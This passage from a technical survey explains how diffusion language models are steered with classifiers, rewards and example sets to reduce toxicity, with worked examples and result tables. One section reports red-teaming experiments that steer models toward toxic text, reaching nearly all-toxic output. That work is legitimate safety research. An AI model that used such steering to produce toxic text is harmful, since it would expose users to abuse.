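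The success rates also include partial credit. For parts of speech, 90.0% is the share of correct words. If the errors were independent, only about 23% of 14-word sentences would be entirely correct, since $0.9^{14}\approx 0.23$. Partial credit is reasonable for grammar but less so for toxicity, because a single slur can make a whole text toxic. For syntax, the guiding parser and the judging parser also share a design, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

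A developer with several safety rules would want to enforce them together. Li and colleagues tested pairs of requirements by adding the classifiers' log-scores. With semantic content and a syntax tree combined, Diffusion-LM met the content requirement 69.8% of the time and scored 74.8% on syntax, compared with 61.7% and 15.4% for FUDGE. Both of Diffusion-LM's figures are more than ten points below its results on the separate tasks, and its fluency score worsened to 5.92. Combining content with parts of speech gave 63.7% and 69.1%, with a fluency score of 3.46. Requirements can therefore be combined, but how much control and fluency suffer depends on the pair.

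Li and colleagues mentioned toxicity only to say they hoped better control would help reduce it. They also warned that the same control could help someone produce targeted disinformation.

### What it cost

Diffusion-LM was a weaker language model than its autoregressive counterpart. Li and colleagues compared the two by average negative log-probability per token (lower is better), using versions of Diffusion-LM they trained specifically for this measure. Diffusion-LM scored 2.28 on reviews and 3.88 on stories, while the autoregressive model scored 1.77 and 3.05. The Diffusion-LM figures are upper bounds, so the true gap may be smaller.

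More data and a larger model brought the story figure down from 3.88 to 3.10, which the paper describes as partly closing the gap. But the small autoregressive model improved to 2.41 with the same extra data, and at equal size the gap grew from 0.83 to 1.18. The samples also have problems. In one unguided story, a man finds the perfect toothbrush in a shop but buys it only after he gets home ("When he got home , he bought it .").

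Diffusion-LM was also slow. Even with 200 steps, it took 7 times as long as an autoregressive model to generate text, and the story model needed all 2,000 steps to keep its quality. It was more competitive with other guided methods, generating 50 texts in about 80 seconds, compared with 50 seconds for FUDGE and 80 minutes for PPLM. The PPLM comparison is a little unfair because PPLM generated texts one at a time, while the other two generated them in batches.

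### SSD-LM: changing probabilities instead of vectors

SSD-LM, Han and colleagues' model that can be guided by ready-made classifiers, has 400 million parameters and was trained on 9 billion tokens of web text. It generates text in blocks of 25 tokens.

SSD-LM represents each token as a vector with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The token's own entry is +5 and all the others are −5. Han and colleagues call this "almost-one-hot", after one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The model adds noise to these entries and learns to remove it. Rounding the result to a token only requires finding the largest entry.

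At each denoising step the network produces a score, or logit, $\ell_i$ for every token $i$ at every position. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

The classifier receives the blend of token vectors that these probabilities define, together with the text so far. Guidance adds its gradient to the logits:

$$\ell'=\ell+\lambda\,\nabla_\ell f_\phi(c\mid \ell,\ \text{context}).$$

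Here $\lambda$ multiplies the classifier's term, so a larger value means more control, whereas in Diffusion-LM it means less. The program then converts $\ell'$ back into an almost-one-hot vector, an operation called projection, and adds fresh noise for the next step. Greedy projection picks the token with the highest logit, while sampling projection draws one at random according to the probabilities. The program backpropagates only through the classifier, not the diffusion model, which saves time at every step.

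Take the last word of *The cook was …* and suppose that only two words are possible. The model gives *stupid* a logit of 2.0 and *late* a logit of 1.0, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The classifier prefers polite text, and its gradient is −0.3 for *stupid* and +0.3 for *late*. With $\lambda=2$ the update is

$$(2.0,\ 1.0)+2\times(-0.3,\ +0.3)=(1.4,\ 1.6).$$

The new probabilities are 0.45 for *stupid* and 0.55 for *late*. Greedy projection picks *late*, setting its entry to +5 and that of *stupid* to −5. This turns a 55% probability into near-certainty before noise is added again. Sampling projection would still pick *stupid* 45% of the time.

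Under greedy projection, guidance switches the word only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.67. Below that value, the step ends exactly as it would have without a classifier.

The threshold also depends on how confident the model is. When only two words are possible, the softmax makes the gradient proportional to the product of their probabilities, which in the example is $0.73\times0.27\approx0.20$. If the model gave *stupid* a probability of 99%, the product would be about 0.01, and the classifier's push would fall by a factor of about 20, to 0.015. The gap between the logits would also grow from 1 to 4.6. All else being equal, switching the word would then take a $\lambda$ of roughly 150. The push is therefore weakest when the model is most confident in the insult, which may be why Han and colleagues tried values as large as 100, 500 and 2,000.

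In one published sample run of 2,500 steps, the block starts as the word *the* repeated, has a recognisable topic after about 1,600 steps, and hardly changes in the last 500. If the classifier first flagged the text during those last steps, guidance would come too late unless the gradient were strong enough to change words that had already stabilised.

### The sentiment test

Han and colleagues tested guidance on sentiment, with 15 short prompts and 20 positive and 20 negative continuations for each. They downloaded a popular sentiment classifier that its developers had trained on tweets and used it unchanged. The judging classifier had learned from Yelp reviews instead. For continuations of 50 tokens the results were:

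| Method | Right sentiment, judging classifier | Right sentiment, guiding classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-LM | 94.1% | 99.0% | 23.1 |
| GeDi | 99.2% | – | 107.3 |
| DExperts | 94.8% | – | 37.1 |
| MuCoLa | 86.0% | – | 27.8 |
| PPLM | 60.7% | 73.6% | 29.0 |
| FUDGE | 59.1% | – | 8.4 |

GeDi controls sentiment best but produces poor text. FUDGE has the lowest perplexity but barely controls sentiment, given that chance accuracy is 50%. SSD-LM nearly matches DExperts on control, with much lower perplexity and no specially trained component, whereas DExperts and GeDi both need extra language models trained on the attribute. Mix and Match, the only other tested method that could use a downloaded classifier, reached 93.8% accuracy as measured by its guiding classifier but only 68.6% as measured by the judge, with a perplexity of 122.

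SSD-LM's results are weaker on shorter texts. At 20 tokens, the length of continuations in RealToxicityPrompts, it scored 88.0% with a perplexity of 41.6. MuCoLa, which steers an autoregressive model with gradients, did better on both, with 88.3% and 30.3. At 12 tokens SSD-LM fell to 79.3%, below DExperts, MuCoLa and GeDi. The gap between SSD-LM's scores from the classifier that guided it and the one used to evaluate it also widened, from 5 points at 50 tokens to 11 at 12 tokens. Han and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers, so small differences between methods mean little.

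SSD-LM also generated better text than Diffusion-LM. Han and colleagues trained a version of each on the story collection and had them continue unseen stories. The continuations had a perplexity of 22.9 for SSD-LM and 36.0 for Diffusion-LM, compared with 18.6 for the human originals. SSD-LM's training could also start from the weights of an existing language model. When Han and colleagues tried this with Diffusion-LM, its output was nonsense, with a perplexity of 73,157.

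SSD-LM's biggest weakness was its speed. With 1,000 denoising steps, it took 25 seconds to generate a block of 25 tokens, which was too slow for a chatbot regardless of the classifier used.

### A later test on toxicity

Han and colleagues acknowledged that SSD-LM, like any model trained on web data, could produce toxic text, and left safety classifiers to future work. In *Don't Let It Fade*, Kim and Do (2025) directly compared both systems on detoxification, alongside autoregressive methods of the same size, about 330 million parameters. Lower is better in every column.

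| Method | Average toxicity | Maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 30.6 | 59.7 | 107.4 |
| GeDi | 22.0 | 36.1 | 98.8 |
| DExperts | 15.1 | 32.0 | 48.0 |
| Diffusion-LM | 21.8 | – | 131.2 |
| SSD-LM | 24.6 | 50.3 | 58.3 |
| TESS | 14.6 | 32.3 | 58.8 |

SSD-LM does better than PPLM but worse than DExperts on all three measures. Its good result on sentiment did not carry over to this task. Diffusion-LM generated text without prompts, so its toxicity isn't comparable with the other models', but its perplexity is the worst in the table. TESS, a later model of the same type as SSD-LM, roughly matches DExperts on toxicity with somewhat worse perplexity.

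The team that reported these figures has a competing method, so it had less reason than SSD-LM's inventors to find the best settings for SSD-LM. The table also omits unguided models, so it ranks the methods without showing how much toxicity each one removed. Still, it doesn't suggest that guiding a diffusion model with a classifier beats a good autoregressive method at the same size. Kim and Do attribute part of the weakness to later denoising steps that overwrite the classifier's edits.

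### Continuous diffusion by 2026

*TESS* (2023), a successor to SSD-LM, kept the vectors over the vocabulary but used far fewer steps. Its news summaries scored 35.6 with 10 steps, 39.6 with 100 and 39.7 with 1,000 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries. In *TESS 2*, Tae, Ivison and colleagues (2025) converted a strong autoregressive model into a diffusion model that follows instructions. They steer it with a reward model, which rates how good an answer is. According to the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), the method averages token vectors weighted by their predicted probabilities, feeds the result to the reward model and adds a multiple of the gradient to the logits. This is SSD-LM's update with a reward in place of a sentiment score. The purpose was better answers, but a developer could apply the same update with a reward model trained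 to rate harmlessness.

Most of the field moved to masked diffusion. Besides the familiar problem with rounding, *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites the fact that a small change in a vector can greatly change the meaning. This sensitivity matters for guidance, which works by making small changes to vectors. In February 2026, *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reported that masked diffusion "currently dominates" among the approaches that work on tokens directly, although its own results cast doubt on whether that should last.

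Classifier guidance also did badly on a harder test. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) applied it to PLAID, a continuous model from 2023, and required the output to match an exact format. The researchers trained three classifiers with different access to the model's internal state, in case missing information was the problem. Guidance raised the classifier scores as intended, from an average of 0.4 to 0.6 with the best classifier, but hardly any more texts met the requirement. The success rate for JSON, a data format with strict rules about brackets and quotation marks, was 0%.

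This fits with Diffusion-LM's high syntax scores, because those gave credit for partial matches and the JSON test did not. For safety, the comparison suggests that guidance may lower the average toxicity of a model's output without guaranteeing that particular content never appears. A better classifier might have done more, since the best one tested had an area under the curve of only 0.81, meaning that it ranked a random valid example above a random invalid one 81% of the time.

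Continuous diffusion has recently become competitive again. In April 2026, *LangFlow* (2026) reported better text than the best token-based diffusion models of the same size, with somewhat less variety. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, scaled the approach to 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their model family, Nemotron-Labs-Sigma, resembles a scaled-up Diffusion-LM. It adds Gaussian noise to learned vectors of 16 numbers per token, the same size as in the restaurant model, but it writes in blocks of 32 tokens and starts from the weights of an autoregressive model. Yang and colleagues report that it outperforms masked and autoregressive models on standard tests of mathematics and programming. Training such models from scratch still takes a lot of compute. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) estimates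 that a modernised continuous model needs about 20 times as much as an autoregressive one.

The new continuous models rarely use a separate classifier. Sigma's developers use classifier-free guidance to get more correct answers in mathematics and code. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) reports that current continuous models rely on classifier-free guidance or on autoguidance, which exaggerates the difference between a model and a weaker version of it. Hybrids such as STAR-LDM still use classifier gradients. In STAR-LDM, Lovelace and colleagues apply them to the plan.

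In principle, SSD-LM's update would fit Sigma well. Sigma also predicts a probability for every token at each step and uses those probabilities to blend the token vectors, so a classifier could receive the same kind of input. The classifier would have to share Sigma's tokenizer, which comes from Mistral NeMo and has 131,072 tokens. Llama Guard 3 splits text differently, so a developer could not attach it without retraining.

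## Guiding masked diffusion, where tokens have no gradient

Diffusion-LM and SSD-LM use a classifier's gradient to make small changes to continuous values. Masked diffusion can only replace a token or leave it unchanged, so those updates can't be applied. The classifier can still score drafts, so a program can test replacements and favour those that score well, but the number of possible replacements makes this difficult.

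### Counting the possible next drafts

Bayes' rule applies to a single denoising step as well as to a finished text. If $x_t$ is the current draft and $x_s$ a possible next one, the guided probability is

$$p_\gamma(x_s \mid x_t, c)=\frac{p(x_s\mid x_t)\,p(c\mid x_s)^\gamma}{\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x_t)\,p(c\mid x')^\gamma}.$$

The numerator takes one classifier call, but the denominator takes one for every draft that could come next. With $L$ positions and a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, there are up to $N^L$ such drafts. For 64 positions and 50,000 tokens, that is more than $10^{300}$ calls, so no program can compute the sum.

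If only one position may change at a time, the number of candidates falls sharply to $64\times 50{,}000$, or 3.2 million classifier calls per step. This is still impractical, because a classifier that scored 10,000 drafts a second would need more than five minutes for each step. Masked diffusion requires fewer calls because filled positions don't need to be scored. A developer could also score only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, which would take at most 1,280 calls per step.

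Changing one position at a time sounds like a crude compromise, but Nisonoff, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models*, show that it is exact if time runs continuously instead of in steps. When noise acts on each position independently, the probability that two positions change at exactly the same instant is zero. The program therefore needs to consider only the drafts that differ from the current one in a single token. Each such change has a rate, meaning how often it happens per unit of time, and guidance multiplies that rate by a ratio of classifier scores:

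$$R_\gamma(x\to\tilde x\mid c)=\left[\frac{p(c\mid\tilde x)}{p(c\mid x)}\right]^{\gamma}R(x\to\tilde x).$$

In the second section, the draft *The cook was □ .* had a score of 0.65, because it could still become *late* (0.95) or *stupid* (0.2). At $\gamma=1$, guidance multiplies the rate for *stupid* by 0.2/0.65 = 0.31 and the rate for *late* by 0.95/0.65 = 1.46. At $\gamma=4$, the factors are 0.009 for *stupid* and 4.6 for *late*.

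In practice, a program has to take steps of finite length, and several positions may change during one step. The result is exact only in the limit of very short steps, but developers want to run these models with long steps.

### Guiding every position separately

Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models*, work with ordinary steps. They assume that, given the current draft, the guided distribution factorises, so that the program can choose the token at each position independently of the others. Write $x_t^{\ell\to v}$ for the current draft with token $v$ placed at position $\ell$ and everything else unchanged. The probability of $v$ at that position becomes

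$$p_\gamma(x_s^{\ell}=v\mid x_t,c)=\frac{p(c\mid x_t^{\ell\to v})^{\gamma}\;p(x_s^{\ell}=v\mid x_t)}{\sum_{u}p(c\mid x_t^{\ell\to u})^{\gamma}\;p(x_s^{\ell}=u\mid x_t)}.$$

The sum now runs over $N$ tokens instead of $N^L$ drafts. Schiff and colleagues describe the method as FUDGE adapted to diffusion. The classifier scores candidates for every open position instead of only the next token. As in Diffusion-LM, it has to learn from noisy drafts.

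All positions together still need $L\times N$ calls, the 3.2 million from before, and both papers use the same trick to avoid them. A neural classifier receives each token as a one-hot vector. Only one-hot vectors correspond to real tokens, but the network will calculate a score for any vector in between, so its score does have a gradient. The gradient gives a first-order (straight-line) estimate of what each replacement would do:

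$$\log p(c\mid\tilde x)\approx\log p(c\mid x_t)+(\tilde x-x_t)^{\top}\nabla_{x_t}\log p(c\mid x_t).$$

One pass forward through the classifier and one backward then provide estimates for all 3.2 million candidates.

Suppose the gradient at the fourth position of *The cook was □ .* is 0 for the mask, 0.4 for *late* and −1.1 for *stupid*. The estimated score for *late* is $0.65\times e^{0.4}\approx 0.97$, and for *stupid* it is $0.65\times e^{-1.1}\approx 0.22$. Both are close to the true scores of 0.95 and 0.2. But replacing a mask with a word is a large jump, so the slope at the mask can give a poor estimate. If the value for *late* had been 0.6, the estimate would have been 1.18, which is too high to be a probability.

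Nisonoff and colleagues found that the estimate usually worked about as well as exact scoring, and better for one of eight proteins. They suspect that their classifier was poorly calibrated on noisy drafts and that exact guidance followed its mistakes more closely. However, proteins have only about 20 building blocks, so the estimate may not work as well for ranking 50,000 words.

Classifier-free guidance avoids the counting problem because the diffusion model already predicts a probability for every token at every position. Schiff and colleagues apply the formula from the first section to each position separately:

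$$p_\gamma(x_s^{\ell}=v\mid x_t,c)\ \propto\ p(x_s^{\ell}=v\mid x_t,c)^{\gamma}\;p(x_s^{\ell}=v\mid x_t)^{1-\gamma}.$$

Suppose the model gives *stupid* 40% and *late* 60% without a condition, and 10% and 90% under the condition "polite". At $\gamma=2$ the weights are $0.1^2/0.4=0.025$ for *stupid* and $0.9^2/0.6=1.35$ for *late*, which reduces the probability of *stupid* to 1.8%. Each step takes two predictions, whatever the size of the vocabulary. To get both predictions from one network, Schiff and colleagues randomly hide the condition during training, so a new safety requirement requires retraining the model.

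### When two tokens appear together

The factorisation assumption fails when harm depends on a combination of tokens. For example, suppose a text has two positions, each can be *x* or *y* with probability 0.5, and only *xx* is toxic. Suppose also that the classifier is perfect, even on unfinished drafts, and scores each draft by the probability that the finished text will be non-toxic. It then gives *x□* a score of 0.5, because the mask may still become either token, and *y□* a score of 1.

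Without guidance, *xx* appears a quarter of the time. When the program guides both positions in the same step at $\gamma=1$, *x* has weight $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ at the first position and *y* has weight $0.5\times1=0.5$, so the program draws *x* with probability 1/3. The same holds for the second position. The program draws the two tokens independently, so it produces *xx* with probability 1/9.

If the program reveals one token first, that token is again *x* with probability 1/3. But the classifier can now score *xx* as 0 and *xy* as 1, so the second token must be *y*.

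| Text | Unguided | Guided, both tokens at once | Guided, one token at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *xx* (toxic) | 1/4 | 1/9 | 0 |
| *xy* | 1/4 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| *yx* | 1/4 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| *yy* | 1/4 | 4/9 | 1/3 |

The last column matches Bayes' rule exactly. Guiding both positions at once lets some toxic text through and makes *yy* too common, even with an error-free classifier. Classifier-free guidance would do no better at $\gamma=1$, because a perfectly trained conditional model would predict *x* with probability 1/3 at each position, and two independent draws would again give *xx* 1/9 of the time.

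Raising the guidance scale makes *xx* less likely, but it also suppresses the harmless texts *xy* and *yx*. At $\gamma=4$, with both tokens generated at once, *xx* falls to 0.3%, *xy* and *yx* fall to under 6% each, and *yy* rises to 89%.

Guidance works better with more denoising steps. If each token appears at a random one of $T$ equal steps, the two appear together with probability $1/T$, so at $\gamma=1$ the share of *xx* is $1/(9T)$. This is 11% with one step, 2.2% with five and 0.2% with 50. But the main appeal of diffusion language models is speed, which comes from revealing many tokens per step. Eight tokens revealed together contain 28 pairs, and the classifier has not scored any of them jointly.

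If *x* were a slur, which is toxic on its own, parallel guidance would remove it completely. The danger is greater with words that are harmful only together, such as *Open your sister's diary*. A developer should therefore test a guided model at the decoding speed that users will get, since a good result at one token per step does not carry over to eight tokens per step.

### Noise that leaves every token open to change

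In the basic masked model, *xx* is final once it appears. Uniform noise removes this restriction. Instead of hiding a token behind a mask, it replaces the token with a random one from the vocabulary:

$$x_t=\begin{cases}x_0 & \text{with probability } \alpha_t\\ \text{a random token} & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha_t\end{cases}$$

With uniform noise, nothing in the draft marks which tokens are noise, so the network must treat every token as possibly wrong and can change any of them at each denoising step. If a fast step produces *xx*, the next step can correct it to *xy* or *yx*. Schiff and colleagues argue that this makes uniform noise better suited to guidance than masks.

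The drawback is that the uniform model is a weaker language model. On a standard collection of English news sentences with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, Schiff and colleagues report a perplexity of 22.3 for an autoregressive model, at most 27.0 for a masked model and at most 31.3 for their uniform one. The gap nearly vanishes with small vocabularies, and on molecules, written with 40 symbols, the uniform model is slightly better than the masked one. They attribute this to the number of clean texts that a noisy draft could have come from, which grows quickly with the vocabulary.

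Re-masking, which LLaDA and Dream already use, seems to help steering on text too. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement* (Dang, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports consistently better control with a sampler that re-masks tokens than with the basic masked sampler. But a sampler that re-masks only uncertain predictions will keep an insult that the model predicts with high confidence, unless the sampler also uses the classifier's score to choose which tokens to re-mask.

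### Seven experiments, none on language

Schiff et al. and Nisonoff et al. tested guidance in seven experiments between them: two on DNA, two on molecules, two on images and one on proteins, but none on language. Schiff et al. trained models on English text, but only to measure perplexity without guidance. Nisonoff et al. name text generation as future work.

The clearest case for uniform noise comes from molecules written as strings of symbols. Schiff and colleagues used a classifier to guide generation toward molecules with more rings. They generated 1,024 strings with each method and counted how many described a possible molecule and how many of those molecules were new.

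| Method | Valid | New | Average rings in new molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model with FUDGE | 281 | 104 | 4.89 |
| Masked diffusion with classifier | 113 | 86 | 4.75 |
| Uniform diffusion with classifier | 897 | 432 | 4.84 |

The training molecules had 1.74 rings on average, so all three methods achieved the goal. However, most of the strings the masked model produced were invalid. A guided language model might similarly avoid insults by writing nonsense. The result was less one-sided when the goal was drug-likeness instead of rings. The uniform model produced more valid strings than the masked model (995 versus 418) but fewer new molecules (64 versus 117).

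The team used classifier-free guidance to generate DNA sequences for a given species, then had a separate classifier identify the species of each sequence. Raising the guidance strength $\gamma$ from 1 to 3 improved the uniform model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.91 to 0.94, but lowered the masked model's from 0.88 to 0.78 and the autoregressive model's from 0.87 to 0.74. Stronger guidance also made all three models' sequences less realistic. Another classifier could hardly distinguish the uniform model's sequences from real ones at $\gamma=1$, with an area under the curve of 0.52, but the area rose to 0.87 at $\gamma=3$.

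On images, however, classifier-free guidance helped the masked model more than the uniform one. With 1,000 denoising steps, it reduced the distance between generated and real images (FID, where lower is better) from 33.8 to 15.6 for the masked model and from 33.7 to 23.2 for the uniform one. The uniform model did better when generation used fewer steps. In a test with the condition but no extra guidance, cutting the steps from 1,024 to 128 worsened the masked model's FID from 27.9 to 64.1 and the uniform model's from 26.7 to 30.5. This fits the two-position example, since being unable to change a token does more harm when the model has to choose many at once.

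Nisonoff and colleagues found a similar limit on guidance strength when they generated molecules with models that start from masks. Higher guidance scales produced more invalid strings, and they stopped at $\gamma=2$. On DNA, guiding the tokens directly worked better than an earlier method that applied classifier gradients to continuous vectors of token probabilities, roughly like those SSD-LM uses. When the goal was a protein sequence that folds correctly and stays stable, exact guidance was best or tied for best on seven of the eight proteins. However, they measured stability with the same prediction model that supplied the guidance, so the stability result was not independently checked.

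These results make it plausible that classifiers can guide discrete diffusion on text, but text differs greatly from DNA and molecules. A DNA sequence of 500 letters has about 2,000 possible single-letter replacements, few enough to score exactly, while a block of text has millions of possible single-token replacements. Attributes of text are also harder to measure, since a program can count the rings in a molecule but not the insults in a story.

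### Running several drafts and copying the good ones

Another family of methods leaves the denoising step alone and chooses between drafts. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, call theirs Feynman-Kac steering, after a result in probability theory. Its target is

$$p_\lambda(x)\ \propto\ p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)},$$

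where $r$ is a reward. If the reward is $\log p(c\mid x)$, this is the guidance formula from the first section with $\lambda$ in place of $\gamma$. The program works as follows:

1. It starts $k$ drafts, called particles, and denoises each with the unmodified model.
2. At intervals it has the model predict finished texts from each draft, and the classifier scores them.
3. It draws $k$ new drafts from the old ones, with replacement, so that good drafts are likely to have several copies and bad ones tend to disappear.
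4. It continues denoising. Copies of the same draft develop differently because the sampling is random.

The chance of being copied depends on a weight. A common choice rewards improvement since the last scoring:

$$G_t=e^{\lambda\,[\,r(x_t)-r(x_{t+1})\,]}.$$

Generation runs backwards in time, so $t+1$ here comes before $t$. When the factors from every step in a run are multiplied together, the intermediate rewards cancel and leave $e^{\lambda r(x_0)}$ up to a constant, so frequent scoring doesn't count the same reward twice.

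Suppose four drafts have non-toxicity scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 when the program first compares them. With $\lambda=1$, their expected numbers of copies are 1.7, 1.5, 0.6 and 0.2. With $\lambda=10$, the value Singhal and colleagues used on text, they are 3.1, 0.9 and nearly 0 for the other two. Strong selection therefore reduces variety by leaving several versions of one draft.

The method has two advantages for safety. First, the classifier takes ordinary text and returns a number, so a developer doesn't need its gradient, a shared tokenizer or noisy training data. Even Llama Guard could serve as the scorer. Second, the classifier scores complete texts, so it can detect a harmful combination even when the model revealed the tokens together. In the two-position example, choosing among four independent drafts would yield *xx* only if all four were *xx*, which has a 1 in 256 chance of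 happening.

Early scores are unreliable here too. Singhal and colleagues got better control by predicting 16 texts per draft instead of four and averaging the exponentials of their rewards. Dang and colleagues also found that more predictions helped, but concluded that a single prediction from the most probable tokens made the best use of computing time.

Particle steering needs more computation as the number of drafts grows. In Singhal and colleagues' test on images, generating one unguided image took 2.4 seconds, steering with four particles took 8.1, and gradient guidance of a single image took 20. Yusuf and colleagues compare the speed of their Safety-Aware Denoiser with that of particle steering.

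Two later methods use the computing time differently. Dang and colleagues repeat the whole process, keeping one finished run to compete with the drafts of the next round. With this method, LLaDA-8B reached 90.1% accuracy on school mathematics problems, using only 2.9 drafts on average because it stopped early on easy problems. In *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026) generate several possible next steps for each draft and favour the promising ones before copying any draft. With four drafts, eight candidate steps per draft and four predicted texts per candidate, the classifier scores 128 texts at every denoising step.

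### What particle steering did to toxicity

In all three particle papers, the toxicity results come from steering toward toxic text. Singhal and colleagues present this as red-teaming, the deliberate search for bad behaviour before release. They generated 50-token continuations of 15 short, harmless prompts, like those from the SSD-LM experiments, using two base models, SSD-LM and MDLM (a masked model with 170 million parameters). The steering methods in the table used eight drafts, except gradient guidance, which used one.

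| Model and method | Toxic, guiding classifier | Toxic, judging classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-LM, unguided | 0.4% | 1.2% | 23.2 |
| SSD-LM, gradient guidance | 22.3% | 22.6% | 40.3 |
| SSD-LM, best of eight | 5.0% | 8.1% | 23.0 |
| SSD-LM, particle steering | 25.0% | 29.7% | 23.9 |
| MDLM, unguided | 0.3% | 1.9% | 85.3 |
| MDLM, best of eight | 3.7% | 10.8% | 84.6 |
| MDLM, particle steering | 53.4% | 48.3% | 74.3 |
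| MDLM, particle steering with 16 predictions per draft | 64.7% | 51.7% | 82.9 |

Selecting drafts midway through generation clearly works better than picking the best of eight finished texts. It also barely reduced fluency, whereas the classifier's gradient raised SSD-LM's perplexity by three quarters. All the drafts come from the model itself, so the text should stay about as fluent as before. However, MDLM's perplexity was already poor without selection.

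On 100-token continuations, Yadala Chanchu and colleagues raised the toxic share of MDLM's output from 0.3% to 25% with standard particle steering and to 40% with their best nested method. Steering was less effective on longer text. In a separate test with more drafts, standard steering reached 57% when the classifier scored 50 tokens but 29% when it scored 300, where the best nested method reached 47%. Both results suggest that tests on short continuations will overstate how well a method works on full answers.

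With enough computing time, guidance can make nearly all of the texts toxic. In one of Dang and colleagues' tests on MDLM, 81% of the texts were toxic with a budget of 16 drafts in a single round, and 99% were toxic with 256. They measured toxicity with the same classifier that steered the model, so the true share may be lower. Singhal and colleagues' highest figure was 13 points lower when an independent judge measured it instead of the guiding classifier.

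Reversing the sign of the reward would steer the model away from toxicity, but these experiments had little toxicity to remove. Without guidance, about 0.3% of continuations were toxic, or roughly one in a batch of 300. A proper test would start from prompts that often lead to toxic output, such as those in RealToxicityPrompts.

Generating more drafts reduces accidental toxicity, but only as far as the classifier can detect it. If 4% of a model's drafts are toxic and the program generates four independently, all four will be toxic about once in 400,000 runs. But if the classifier gives a quarter of the toxic drafts the same high score as clean ones, about 1% of the output will still be toxic even if it catches all the others, and generating more drafts won't help.

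It is harder to avoid a harmful output when the model nearly always complies with a harmful prompt. If 95% of drafts are harmful, eight independent drafts will all be harmful about two-thirds of the time, leaving the program no harmless draft to choose. Copying promising drafts midway improves the odds only if some drafts start turning toward a refusal early enough for the classifier to detect it.

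## Steering with examples or internal representations instead of a classifier

Gradient guidance and particle steering both need a classifier to score unfinished drafts. Three methods from 2026 use something simpler. The Safety-Aware Denoiser steers away from a set of example texts, ILRR steers toward a single example text, and DLM-SWAI uses a table with one score for each token in the vocabulary.

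### Subtracting the unsafe prediction

Yusuf and colleagues adapted the Safety-Aware Denoiser from a 2025 method for images and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Suppose that every text in the training data is either safe or unsafe, and that $w$ is the probability that the current draft came from an unsafe one. The model's prediction of the clean text is then a mixture:

$$\text{data} = (1-w)\,\text{safe} + w\,\text{unsafe}.$$

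Here "data" is the model's ordinary prediction, and "safe" and "unsafe" are the predictions it would make if it had learned from only one kind of text. Solving for the safe prediction gives

$$\text{safe} = \text{data} + \beta\,(\text{data} - \text{unsafe}), \qquad \beta = \frac{w}{1-w}.$$

The weight $\beta$ is the odds that the draft came from an unsafe text. It is close to 0 when the draft looks harmless and reaches 1 when the draft is equally likely to have come from a safe or an unsafe text.

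For *The cook was □ .*, the model gives *stupid* a probability of 40% and *late* 60%. Suppose a quarter of the texts that fit this draft are unsafe, and 80% of those end in *stupid*. Then $\beta = 1/3$, and the safe prediction for *stupid* is $0.4 + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.4-0.8) \approx 0.27$. The word keeps some probability because some safe texts contain it too.

The model already supplies the data prediction. For the unsafe prediction, the program needs a negation set of $N$ example texts $x_0^{(1)},\dots,x_0^{(N)}$ and takes a weighted average of them:

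$$\text{unsafe} \approx \sum_{n=1}^{N} x_0^{(n)}\,\frac{q(x_t\mid x_0^{(n)})}{\sum_{m} q(x_t\mid x_0^{(m)})}.$$

The factor $q(x_t\mid x_0^{(n)})$ is the probability that masking would turn example $n$ into the current draft. If every visible token matches the example, it is the product of one factor of $\alpha_t$ per visible token and one factor of $1-\alpha_t$ per mask. Otherwise, it is zero. With the draft *The □ was □ .*, the examples *The cook was stupid.* and *The boss was useless.* get equal weight, and *You are an idiot.* gets none. The unsafe prediction for the fourth position therefore gives *stupid* and *useless* a probability of one half each.

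The exact $\beta$ would require comparing the draft with all the safe training data as well, which is far too much to do at every step. Yusuf and colleagues estimate only the unsafe side, as the average of $q(x_t\mid x_0^{(n)})$ over the negation set, and multiply it by a constant $\eta$ that the developer chooses. One guided step then runs as follows:

1. The model predicts the clean text from the draft.
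2. The program compares the draft with every example in the negation set, which gives the unsafe prediction and the weight.
3. It moves the model's prediction away from the unsafe one.
4. The model's usual sampler fills in tokens from the result.

In the main tests, the program applies guidance only during the first quarter of the denoising steps, because applying it for too long damages the text. It also computes the unsafe prediction without the user's prompt, so it can use the same negation set for every prompt.

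### Where the working version leaves the theorem

The identity is exact, but the program that Yusuf and colleagues tested replaces nearly every part of it with an approximation.

The matching rule gives an example a score of zero if any visible token in the draft differs from it. Because the model writes the draft itself instead of filling in a masked copy of an example, no example matches every visible token after a few steps. The program uses a relaxed kernel, a matching rule that gives mismatched tokens a small score instead of zero. It also uses the average score per token, because the product over hundreds of tokens would round to zero.

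These repairs change the method substantially. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a quarter of the draft visible, the published formulas give a score of about 0.57 to an example that matches every visible token and about 0.04 to one that matches none. If the negation set contains one example that fully matches and 999 that match nothing, the exact rule would take the entire unsafe prediction from the matching example. With the repairs, that example supplies about 1.5%, so the unsafe prediction is close to a plain average of the negation set, whatever the draft contains.

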